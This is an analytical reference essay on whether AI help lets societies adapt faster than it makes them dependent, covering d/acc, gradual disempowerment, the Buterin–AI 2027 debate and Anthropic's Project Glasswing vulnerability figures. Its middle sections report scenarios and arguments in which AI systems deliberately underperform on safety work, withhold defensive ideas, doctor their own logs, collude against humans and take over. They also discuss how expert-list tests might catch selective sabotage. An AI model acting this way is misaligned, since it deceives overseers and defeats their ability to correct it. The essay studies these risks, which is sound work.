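# Whether AI help lets societies adapt faster than it makes them dependent

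## The claim, the objection and how to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) brings new dangers, from automated hacking to help with designing pathogens. Governments and companies can respond by limiting what AI systems can do and who may use them. They can also prepare the rest of society to cope, for example by repairing vulnerable software, stockpiling masks and changing laws. Researchers call this preparation societal adaptation. AI can do some of this work, since a system that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners.

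People disagree about how large that share should be. Some expect AI to help societies find problems, draft responses and rebuild lost capacity fast enough to stay safe as AI grows more powerful. Others object that people would have to trust this help just when they had reason to doubt AI, and that by using it they would slowly lose the ability to act without it.

*Adaptation* here means a society's whole response to a new danger, from noticing it to having a remedy in wide use. *Unassisted capacity* is what people and institutions can still do without AI, and it may shrink as they use AI. *Dependence* is how far performance would fall from its present level if AI help went away or its users could no longer trust it. Heavy use need not mean dependence. A clinic whose doctors consult a model every hour depends on it little if they would do nearly as well alone.

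### Where the two positions come from

The best-known version of the optimistic position is *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He proposes *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that can harm them. For pandemics, he imagines a pipeline that runs from automatic outbreak detection to vaccines that people can make locally and give themselves by nasal spray, all within a month. He is confident because newer technology has fixed problems that older technology caused, such as smog and damage to the ozone layer, though only because people worked at it and governments signed treaties.

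Smog and the ozone hole are slightly too reassuring as precedents. They gave people decades to react, whereas Buterin himself thinks that a hostile superintelligent AI might leave nobody to build the next version. Very little of his programme needs AI. For biological defence, he lists air filters, ultraviolet lamps, masks and cheap tests. Besides speed, he wants protection that gives no extra power to a central authority. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), describes the aim as safety without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A country that defended its hospitals and power grid with one company's model might adapt quickly but would not meet that aim. The objection he found most compelling was that if superintelligence is only a few years off, there is no time to build the good things first. Later that year he argued the point in a response to the scenario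 *AI 2027*.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for treating adaptation as a goal in its own right. Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of an AI capability as given and ask how to reduce the harm that follows. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing emails that trick a firm's staff into giving up passwords. The firm can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the thieves steal is worth less (remedy). A society adapts by repeatedly identifying risks, assessing possible responses, putting some into practice and measuring whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They want governments to encourage defensive AI because they think the newest systems could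 find and fix flaws faster than older, widely available systems can exploit them.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that societies have a limited time to adapt to a dangerous AI ability. The first model with the ability is expensive and its maker usually keeps it private, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, until anyone can have it. During this interval, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can lengthen it by delaying the spread of the ability or by forecasting it earlier. Like Buterin, Toner lists many defences that need no AI, including stockpiles of protective equipment, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and plans for recovery after a large cyberattack. She acknowledges that very fast progress could overwhelm the strategy. She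 designed it for human misuse and is much less hopeful that it would help against AI systems that escape human control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry about dependence. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI takes over the work, every state could drift in that direction. People would still vote and shop, but they would have less money and less leverage.

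This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before AI can do the job, which makes the handover harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Officials who want to review an AI system's decisions may find them too complex and turn to more AI for the review. By the time people want to change course, they may no longer be able to. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar scenario, *passive loss of control*, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for important functions.

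This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully, so better-behaved models would not prevent it. But the argument rests on incentives and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they report no measurements, so a reader cannot tell from their work how far along any real society is. They also don't tell people to refuse AI help, and their remedies include AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. On the other side, Bernardi and colleagues include growing reliance on AI decision-makers among their three worked examples of a threat, to the point where only AI auditors can follow what the AI has done. The two sides disagree mostly about which help to accept and on what terms.

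### Losing access and losing trust

AI help can become unavailable or unreliable. *Loss of access* means that the help stops because of an outage, an order, a refusal or a supplier's decision. *Loss of trust* means that the help is still available but its users have reason to think it may mislead them.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a similar split in the regulation of banks and insurers. Rules such as the European Union's AI Act cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while rules on operational resilience cover whether a service keeps running when part of it breaks. Separate departments handle the two and rarely share a register, so a bank can have a model that passes every review but no rehearsed way to operate without it.

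The reverse case is worse. Shelby imagines a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. The service is "continuously available and continuously wrong", so monitors that check for outages show it as healthy.

Outages and bad answers need different remedies. To prepare for an outage, the lender can sign up a second supplier or keep an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines. Neither step ensures that the answers are right. The downloaded model keeps any faults from its training, and the second supplier's model may share *correlated errors* with the first, which are mistakes that different models tend to make on the same questions, so that one fails to catch the other's. To guard against bad answers, the lender needs a way to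 check them, and the check is only as good as its *trusted base*, the parts of the checking process that must be correct for its verdict to mean anything. A small, well-understood trusted base lets people use work from a model they don't trust, but it doesn't help them if the model becomes unavailable.

The drift Shelby describes is at least accidental. A *misaligned model* pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly while appearing helpful, and it could perform well only where people check its work. It could also practise *deliberate underperformance*, doing a task worse than it can or leaving out its best ideas without saying so. This makes checking less reliable, because even a good check that catches wrong answers can't examine a better answer the model withheld.

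People who stop trusting a model will usually want to switch it off, and then they lose access to it too. An institution that cannot work without its model therefore cannot act on its suspicions, even when they are well founded. Being able to work without the model helps whether people have lost trust or access, provided that somebody notices the problem in time to use that ability.

### Response time is a sum

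Proponents often describe AI help in terms of speed, and large speed-ups on single tasks are easy to find, but a society's response to a danger involves several tasks. Someone has to find the danger, check that it is real, decide what to do, build the remedy and deploy it. If each stage waits for the one before, the total response time is the sum of the times the stages take.

Suppose that finding a danger takes 10 days, checking it 5, deciding on a response 14, and building and deploying the remedy 30, for a total of 59 days. If AI makes finding the danger ten times faster, that stage drops to 1 day and the total to 50, so the whole response is 1.18 times as fast. Even if finding it were instant, 49 days would remain. If AI also made the checking instant, the total would be 44 days, nearly all of them spent on meetings, manufacturing and installation.

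In practice, the stages overlap, which can shorten the total time, but they also interfere with one another. If finding a problem takes a tenth of the effort and people find ten times as many, a backlog forms at the checking stage, and the later stages take longer than they did before AI.

Adaptation may be slow even when the necessary knowledge exists. Society took decades to act against smoking after people broadly understood the harm, and Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. An AI system might help with some of these problems, but finding the next carcinogen faster would have done little for smokers in the meantime. Buterin's one-month vaccine is therefore a more serious proposal than it first looks, because a self-administered spray made nearby addresses delays in deployment. Measures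 already in place, such as an air filter that has been running for a year, do better still because they have no response time.

A speed-up of 1.18 can still decide the outcome if the deadline falls between day 50 and day 59. Toner's buffer sets that deadline, and the lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough present-day measure of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average. The 59-day response fits easily within four months, but a response that needs new legislation in several countries almost certainly does not. The four-month figure comes from a general index of capability, so the gap for a particular skill such as hacking could be wider or narrower. Good forecasting would also let the response begin earlier. But progress in AI shortens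 some stages of the response and can also shorten the buffer.

### When relying on AI pays

Speed has to be set against what happens on a bad day. The rule below is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the works above. Let U be an institution's output without AI, A its output with AI that works, and M its output when the AI fails. If the chance of failure is p, relying on AI yields (1 − p)A + pM on average. That beats U as long as

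p < (A − U)/(A − M).

The fraction divides the gain from AI by dependence, defined earlier as the difference between present performance and performance after a failure.

Take U = 100 and A = 300, so that AI triples output. Suppose first that failure means the AI is withdrawn, and that the staff, out of practice, now manage only 60 without it (M = 60). The limit is 200/240, so relying on AI is worthwhile unless it is absent more than 83% of the time. If the staff had kept their old skills, M would be 100 and the limit would be 100%, so the only reason not to rely on a model that may be withdrawn is the skill people lose while using it. Now suppose that failure means harm, with M = −500, because the institution keeps acting on advice that damages it. The limit falls to 200/800, or 25%.

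It is also easier to tell whether one of the two limits has been crossed than the other. Outages leave a record, so a manager can count them. Cases where a model misleads its users without being caught don't get counted, so people know less about the chance of being misled, even though it matters more than the chance of an outage.

The rule can trap an institution that applies it again every year, because it favours AI more strongly as the staff get worse at working without it. Once their performance without AI has fallen from 100 to 60, the alternative to AI is also 60. Setting U = 60 in the formula raises the limit for withdrawal from 83% to 100%, and the limit for active harm from 25% to 30%. Each decision is sensible when it is made, yet the institution becomes weaker, which is the mechanism that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

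The rule also treats each institution in isolation. If a hundred hospitals each have a 10% chance of losing their AI in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten will lose it each year and the other ninety can take their patients. If all hundred rent the same model, they will all lose it together about one year in ten, with nowhere to send patients. The average number of failures is the same, so the rule rates both cases equally. Shelby thinks finance is building this kind of shared dependency on a handful of model suppliers, and that no single firm can see it from its own position or fix it through its own controls.

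Averages are also misleading when a loss is permanent. A 5% yearly chance of active harm is far below the 25% limit, and over many years the gains would easily outweigh the losses if a society could recover from every failure. But over twenty years, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. If a society cannot recover from that failure, it won't get the later gains that were supposed to offset it.

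## The 2025 dispute between Vitalik Buterin and the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI, and one of its two endings is a permanent loss of this kind. In this "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals its makers never intended. Its overseers see troubling but circumstantial evidence of these goals. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, they vote 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government and armed forces. The United States and China later replace their leading AIs with a shared system, Consensus-1, which those AIs have secretly designed to serve themselves. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills most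 people with engineered diseases and hunts down the survivors with drones.

AI 2027 also depicts dependence on AI. Within a few months of getting Agent-5, senior officials would find it harder to work without it than without a laptop. Humans could probably still switch it off then, but nobody in power wants to.

### Buterin's case for defence

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin published *My response to AI 2027*. He sets aside whether superhuman AI is close and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if technology advances that fast, the defenders should get some of it too.

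The final attack in AI 2027 depends on diseases spreading unnoticed. Buterin thinks that cleaner air, constant testing and stronger immune responses could together cut the spread of airborne diseases perhaps ten- to twentyfold, and that routine genetic sequencing would make a quiet outbreak hard to hide. He doesn't promise that people would win such a war, but an AI that already holds a lot of power has something to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

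Buterin says these defences can save more than a few hobbyists only if three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack and disable every other country's or city's defences at once. Finally, it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

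Buterin thinks whether security stays under local control depends on whether governments rely on one contractor or build on local and open-source technology. On hacking, he is more optimistic than most experts, as he acknowledges. He argues that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of bugs, but if everyone had one, developers could run it before releasing their software and leave attackers little to exploit. His evidence that software is heading this way is a trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak support for such a large claim. His better argument is that the hundred million superintelligent copies in AI 2027, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, should be able to write secure code for the systems that keep people alive. However, all those copies work for the attacker in the scenario.

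Buterin wants people to resist manipulation with the help of an AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person assisted by a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early example. He doubts that everyone could have such protection in time, but if the important decisions are all made within a few years, protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them may be enough.

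This proposal would work better against scams than against the kind of persuasion described in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately did not give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. Instead, it is extremely good at ordinary lobbying and gives better advice than anyone else. An analyser that looked for tricks would find little to flag in good advice. It would have to notice which options the adviser was playing down, which would require understanding the subject nearly as well as the adviser does.

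### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and commented on it passage by passage. He responded to the idea of a loyal personal AI by saying that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain wrongly thinks it has. He said an academic or a small company might work out the method in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might sabotage the work with regulations and distractions. He also said officials couldn't turn to the second-best AI for protection, because it belongs to the Chinese competitor and is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

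Running a model on one's own machine doesn't answer this, because it secures access to the model without showing whose interests the model serves. But Kokotajlo's reply also rests on an assumption. Buterin objects that AI 2027 assumes defences stand still, and Kokotajlo answers that they do so because every leading AI in the story is misaligned. That makes the story consistent, but it doesn't show that all developers would fail to align their AIs. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, suggested a less demanding test of whether people in 2028 can tell if an AI is aligned. Misaligned AIs would have to hide any method for telling this from people, which Lifland thinks could seriously constrain AIs that are only somewhat superhuman.

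The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that in this scenario AI would invent all the new defensive technology, and the best AIs would be allied with one another. They could fail to invent a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that designs air filters to stop every virus except the one it plans to release. Demski added that even having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

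Kokotajlo gave much the same answer to the charge of inconsistency. Amazing technologies appear in the story in 2028 and 2029, but he imagines that by then the leading companies have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors, and nearly all the inventors are misaligned AIs working together. He acknowledged that the published story doesn't spell this out. Buterin had argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI at a rival company could do so quickly enough, but he doesn't expect there to be one.

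### How an AI could hold back unnoticed

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, doubted that AIs could withhold defences without being detected. If people caught a model failing to offer an insight it was capable of, they could train it to stop, and that training might also remove its misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought the AIs could easily avoid suspicion, and compared them to OpenAI. He argued that a company really worried about concentrated power would develop better ways to govern itself and lobby to make them compulsory. OpenAI doesn't do this, yet hardly anyone treats that as proof of bad intent, because people don't agree on what it should do. OpenBrain's AIs could likewise pay for a showy range of defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop them.

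Davidson then proposed a test in which OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-1, an early model, for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and human experts separately list their own 50. A great idea that appears only on the human list is some evidence that the model is holding back, and the staff can train against it. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to this much trouble and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

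The test works best against an AI that withholds many ideas. Suppose the experts have a 30% chance of thinking of any idea the AI left out, independently of the others. If it leaves out ten, there is a 97% chance that at least one is on their list, but if it leaves out only the idea that would stop it, the chance is 30%. *AI 2027* describes this more selective kind of sabotage. Agent-4 does most of its safety research properly and underperforms only on the small part that might expose it. An honest model would miss some ideas too, so a gap between the lists is a reason to investigate, not proof of sabotage. The test also fails to detect an AI that lists a good project and then does it badly. The experts have to write their list without AI, so the test depends on how well they can work unassisted.

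Kokotajlo applied the test to OpenAI. He said outside experts could easily list ten good governance reforms, and quite possibly OpenAI is carrying out none of them, but nobody makes a fuss, and it wouldn't work if they did. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, replied that a few charities would achieve little, but pressure from the US government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI. OpenBrain's staff have at least that much power over their own AIs.

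Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company whose whole staff wanted defences and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about China, while a few junior employees had doubts. He thought those employees couldn't win the argument because they couldn't tell whether the AI was working against them or behaving reasonably but a little differently from how they would like. Davidson still expected people who didn't want to die to make the effort.

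The exchange ended on a question about how companies behave. Davidson and Kokotajlo were also partly discussing different models. Davidson's test is for Agent-1, which human experts can still keep up with, while Kokotajlo's examples involve Agent-5 and its successors, which they can't. Both could be right if the comparison works well on early models and becomes worthless later. People would then need to use it, and act on the results, while they could still produce a decent list of their own.

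### How much a six-month lead matters

Even if one company had an aligned AI, it might be behind the leader. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month gap would be too big. In September 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, so a six-month gap at that rate equals about 25 years of progress at the old pace. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects that the extra work needed to make an AI safe would delay a company by more than that.

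Davidson replied that six months seems fine when both a takeover and the roll-out of physical infrastructure take years. He thought this should make people happier about a world where only one company solves alignment, and should count against merging all AI projects.

Whether Buterin is right depends on what the attacker has to build. An AI that needs factories and a robot army must wait for construction, so a defender who starts a three-year programme six months late finishes six months after the attacker. A cyberattack may need no construction, so the stronger AI could strike before the weaker one had found the flaw. The two sides also defined success differently. Kokotajlo accepted that good preparation could prevent a quick, total victory for the AI, but said that preventing its eventual victory is much harder. A country such as France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and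 still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Having several developers doesn't help if all their AIs are misaligned. Finnveden expected such AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't cooperate with people instead, since a single defector could expose all the others. He thought people could make more credible offers because they have courts and laws they intend to keep, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden favoured making such offers but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if giving AIs a large share of future resources would keep people safe, he put the chance that people would credibly offer it below 50%. He also doubted that people could judge which AI was telling the truth about the others once all of them were much smarter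 than humans. Thane Ruthenis went further, arguing that any tool an AI supplied to prove its good faith would be poisoned.

### Why the defences don't exist already

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of AI development, raised a more everyday objection. He hadn't read Buterin's essay and was addressing the broader hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI if AI improves gradually. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of the psychosis that chatbots can induce, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous even after Covid-19, so he saw little reason to expect a huge investment in defences before a disaster.

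Nobody in the thread answered Yudkowsky directly, but Buterin's essay contains part of an answer. He says that defensive AI for information exists only in scattered pilots and needs far more effort, and he urges people to build it without predicting that they will. This protects his proposal from Yudkowsky's examples but weakens his original complaint about *AI 2027*, because a forecast in which defences lag isn't unrealistic if defences usually do. In Yudkowsky's examples, the delay comes after people have noticed the danger, and faster invention does little to shorten that delay.

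### The premises each side needs

Kokotajlo agreed with parts of Buterin's essay. He said that reality would probably be messier than a single clean attack with bioweapons, that hostility to open-source AI is riskier if Buterin's view is right, and that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned is a bad plan. He would prefer international coordination of AI development. He disagreed with Buterin's preference for "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because putting everyone in body armour isn't feasible, and he thinks that at least the most powerful AIs have to be aligned.

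Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story in about five pages. It should say what people start building now, where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over after winning the trust of political and business leaders. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective tools, since nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AIs might be undermining anyone who tried. A reader took up the challenge with the Buterin-inspired *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.

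Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, tried something close to this in early 2026 with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, one of which builds an aligned AI called Elara-3. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other. Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but it has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy, and it later spreads to governments that don't want to depend on the United States. In the end, the three leading AIs make a deal, and humans survive and keep the Earth but lose three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

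This outcome is much better than extinction, and it requires changing only a few premises. One is that alignment is slightly easier, and the main author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than colleagues are. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and optimistic. Because it is fiction, it can't show how likely any of this is, but it does illustrate that an honest AI can examine a dishonest one and still leave the human judges unsure.

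Buterin's argument can therefore succeed in two ways. First, a capable, trustworthy AI could defend people against the misaligned one, which requires several comparable developers and at least one aligned model. Kokotajlo's pessimism about this is justified if either condition fails. Second, people could install enough defences before any dangerous AI exists, which doesn't require an aligned superintelligence but does take time.

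### Using AI for defence early

Two essays published on 14 March 2025 propose using AI itself in the time before then. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought suggest speeding up the development of particular applications. These include assistants that help leaders understand fast-moving events, automated negotiation that helps companies or countries reach commitments, better information security, and automated research into AI safety. They want people who work on catastrophic risks to shift towards building such tools and to plan for a world in which thinking is abundant. They argue that if AI takes over safety research early enough compared with research on making AI more capable, safety techniques might keep up with AI's capabilities.

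The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes something similar in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up work on still better AI. In the second, *safe* access to better AI speeds up safety work, which includes developing AI safely, measuring its risks, and being able to hold back development when necessary. He wants to use the second loop to outpace or restrain the first. If AI labour speeds up only capabilities work, he sees little hope that human safety researchers could keep pace on a hard problem without a large slowdown.

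This partly answers Demski, because the AIs that do the early work need not be the ones that later plot against people. *AI 2027* itself describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned and Agent-3 as misaligned but not scheming, and honest only about things its training could verify. It dates the first superhuman coder to March 2027 and Agent-4, the first model to work against its makers, to September. In those six months, people could get a great deal of defensive work out of AI, at least where they can check the results.

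Some of Forethought's applications are harder to check than others. People can test whether software still has a known flaw, but they can't as easily test whether an assistant is explaining a crisis accurately to a head of government. Such an assistant would have much the same job as Agent-5 in its first months. If officials come to rely on an early, honest version, they may trust the next one as much without checking whether it deserves it.

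The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the timetable of *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change economies over decades, because institutions are slow to adopt even very capable technology. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, over policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies create single points of failure. Buterin also fears this concentration, but he tries to show that defence could work even if the assumptions of *AI 2027* were true. Narayanan and Kapoor think those assumptions are wrong, so their approach requires neither a friendly superintelligence nor a rush.

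### What the November 2026 forecast changes

Buterin wrote that his arguments "become more compelling the longer the timelines are", and Kokotajlo agreed that more time would leave more room for defences. For a while, the forecasts moved in Buterin's favour. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. By then the forecasts had begun to shorten again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,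 2026) again reported slightly shorter timelines.

In November, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence came from the evaluation group METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that comes five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

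This mostly hurts the plan to install defences in advance. The end of 2027 is less than fourteen months after the update, and refitting a country's buildings or replacing its power grid's software usually takes longer than that. Buterin could reply, as his essay argues, that faster AI also means faster installation. But an AI that could install lamps and filters everywhere within months would be about as powerful as the AI they are supposed to protect against. It would also arrive at about the same time, and people would have as much reason to doubt it. Until then, human contractors and budgets limit how fast defences can be installed.

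The update also casts doubt on the premise that somebody will have an aligned model. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align this kind of AI researcher. They think China could probably steal the method for training one, and perhaps the model itself. There would then be two powerful developers, but their chances of getting alignment right would not be independent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakened less directly, because a forecast about research inside AI companies doesn't predict how quickly hospitals or ministries will adopt the results. But it would be weakened if the danger came from an AI still inside the company that built it.

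Within twelve months, the AI 2027 group moved its estimates of when superhuman AI will arrive by years in both directions, which is a reason to avoid any defensive plan that works only if it arrives late. Lifland and colleagues respond by calling for an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. Buterin also supports slowing down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and warns that armed forces will try to exempt themselves. Without a slowdown, the most ordinary defenses on his list, such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps, have the best chance because people can buy and install them now rather than wait for better AI.

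## Project Glasswing: finding software flaws faster than they can be fixed

The largest attempt at AI-assisted defence so far has been in software security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic was trying to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. The project also tests Buterin's idea that developers with the best bug finder could leave attackers little to exploit.

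*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published in May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious *vulnerabilities* (flaws an attacker can exploit) in about a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that progress in security is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than find them.

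### From suspected flaw to installed update

Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many commercial products contain such code, but the *maintainers* who look after it are often volunteers. Any crash or suspected vulnerability that the model finds is called a candidate. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a private report for the maintainers. The maintainers then write a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and release it in a new version, which protects users only once they install it. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, which limits how long maintainers have to write the patch and users have to install it.

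One of these flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built a working attack that would let someone forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw, but Anthropic does not say how many of those devices now run the patched version.

The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source work showed these counts on 2 November 2026, for findings made since November 2025:

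| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
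| Patched upstream (in the project's own code) | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Outside firms never reviewed 63% of the 5,087 reports, so the reports can't be read as 85% of the 6,009 valid findings. Anthropic sent the unreviewed reports straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for them, and warns that they may include false positives. Most of the findings the firms confirmed had not gone out as reports. Some were already known bugs, and others were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates have led to a patch.

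One of two backlogs consists of roughly 28,000 candidate flaws that have gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. The firms reviewed 6,376 candidates in about a year. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the rest, even if the models found no more flaws. The firms take the most serious candidates first, so the delay matters less than its length suggests.

Maintainers have 4,458 unpatched reports across 680 projects, an average of between six and seven each. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a typical project patching its reports one at a time would need about three months, and more reports would arrive in the meantime. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Finding flaws now takes less time, but the later stages take longer.

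### The dispute over the figures

The security company VulnCheck called the same programme "a staggering failure". Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. By its count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September, while maintainers had made only 15 fixes.

In *Glasswing*, Patrick Cornelißen (2026), who runs a German site about AI, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 on the dashboard include those and every other reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck's choice of denominator matters more than its numerator. It divides by all the candidates, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and Anthropic has told them about only 5,087. Of those, 12% are fixed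 on Anthropic's count and 4% on VulnCheck's.

VulnCheck also misreads parts of the ledger. It says that Anthropic has made 7,349 findings public, but for most of these the ledger shows little more than a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can recover the flaw from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the details since posting it.

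The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The roughly 1,650 duplicates therefore suggest that there are fewer separate flaws among the candidates than the total implies. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sit in a queue, but that reading doesn't fit the glossary's definition.

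VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and asks whether the findings are much use to attackers. The low count is weak evidence either way, because it could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before anyone attacked or that nobody would have bothered to exploit them.

Both companies have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model, while VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, ends its critique with an advertisement for its own products. The largest unknown is what the partners have done in private, and neither company can settle that. When a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and patches it without announcing it, the dashboard doesn't count it. The 10,000 serious flaws the partners found in the first month could easily outweigh everything in the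 table, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of them the partners fixed. It has given only hints, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

VulnCheck is right that fixes lag far behind, even by Anthropic's figures. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the 90-day period had barely begun. By November, the share patched was 12%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later figure covers flaws of every severity and many of the reports were recent, but patching still hadn't caught up after six months. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months in hacking, as they do in general, attackers could have had an equivalent of Mythos Preview by August.

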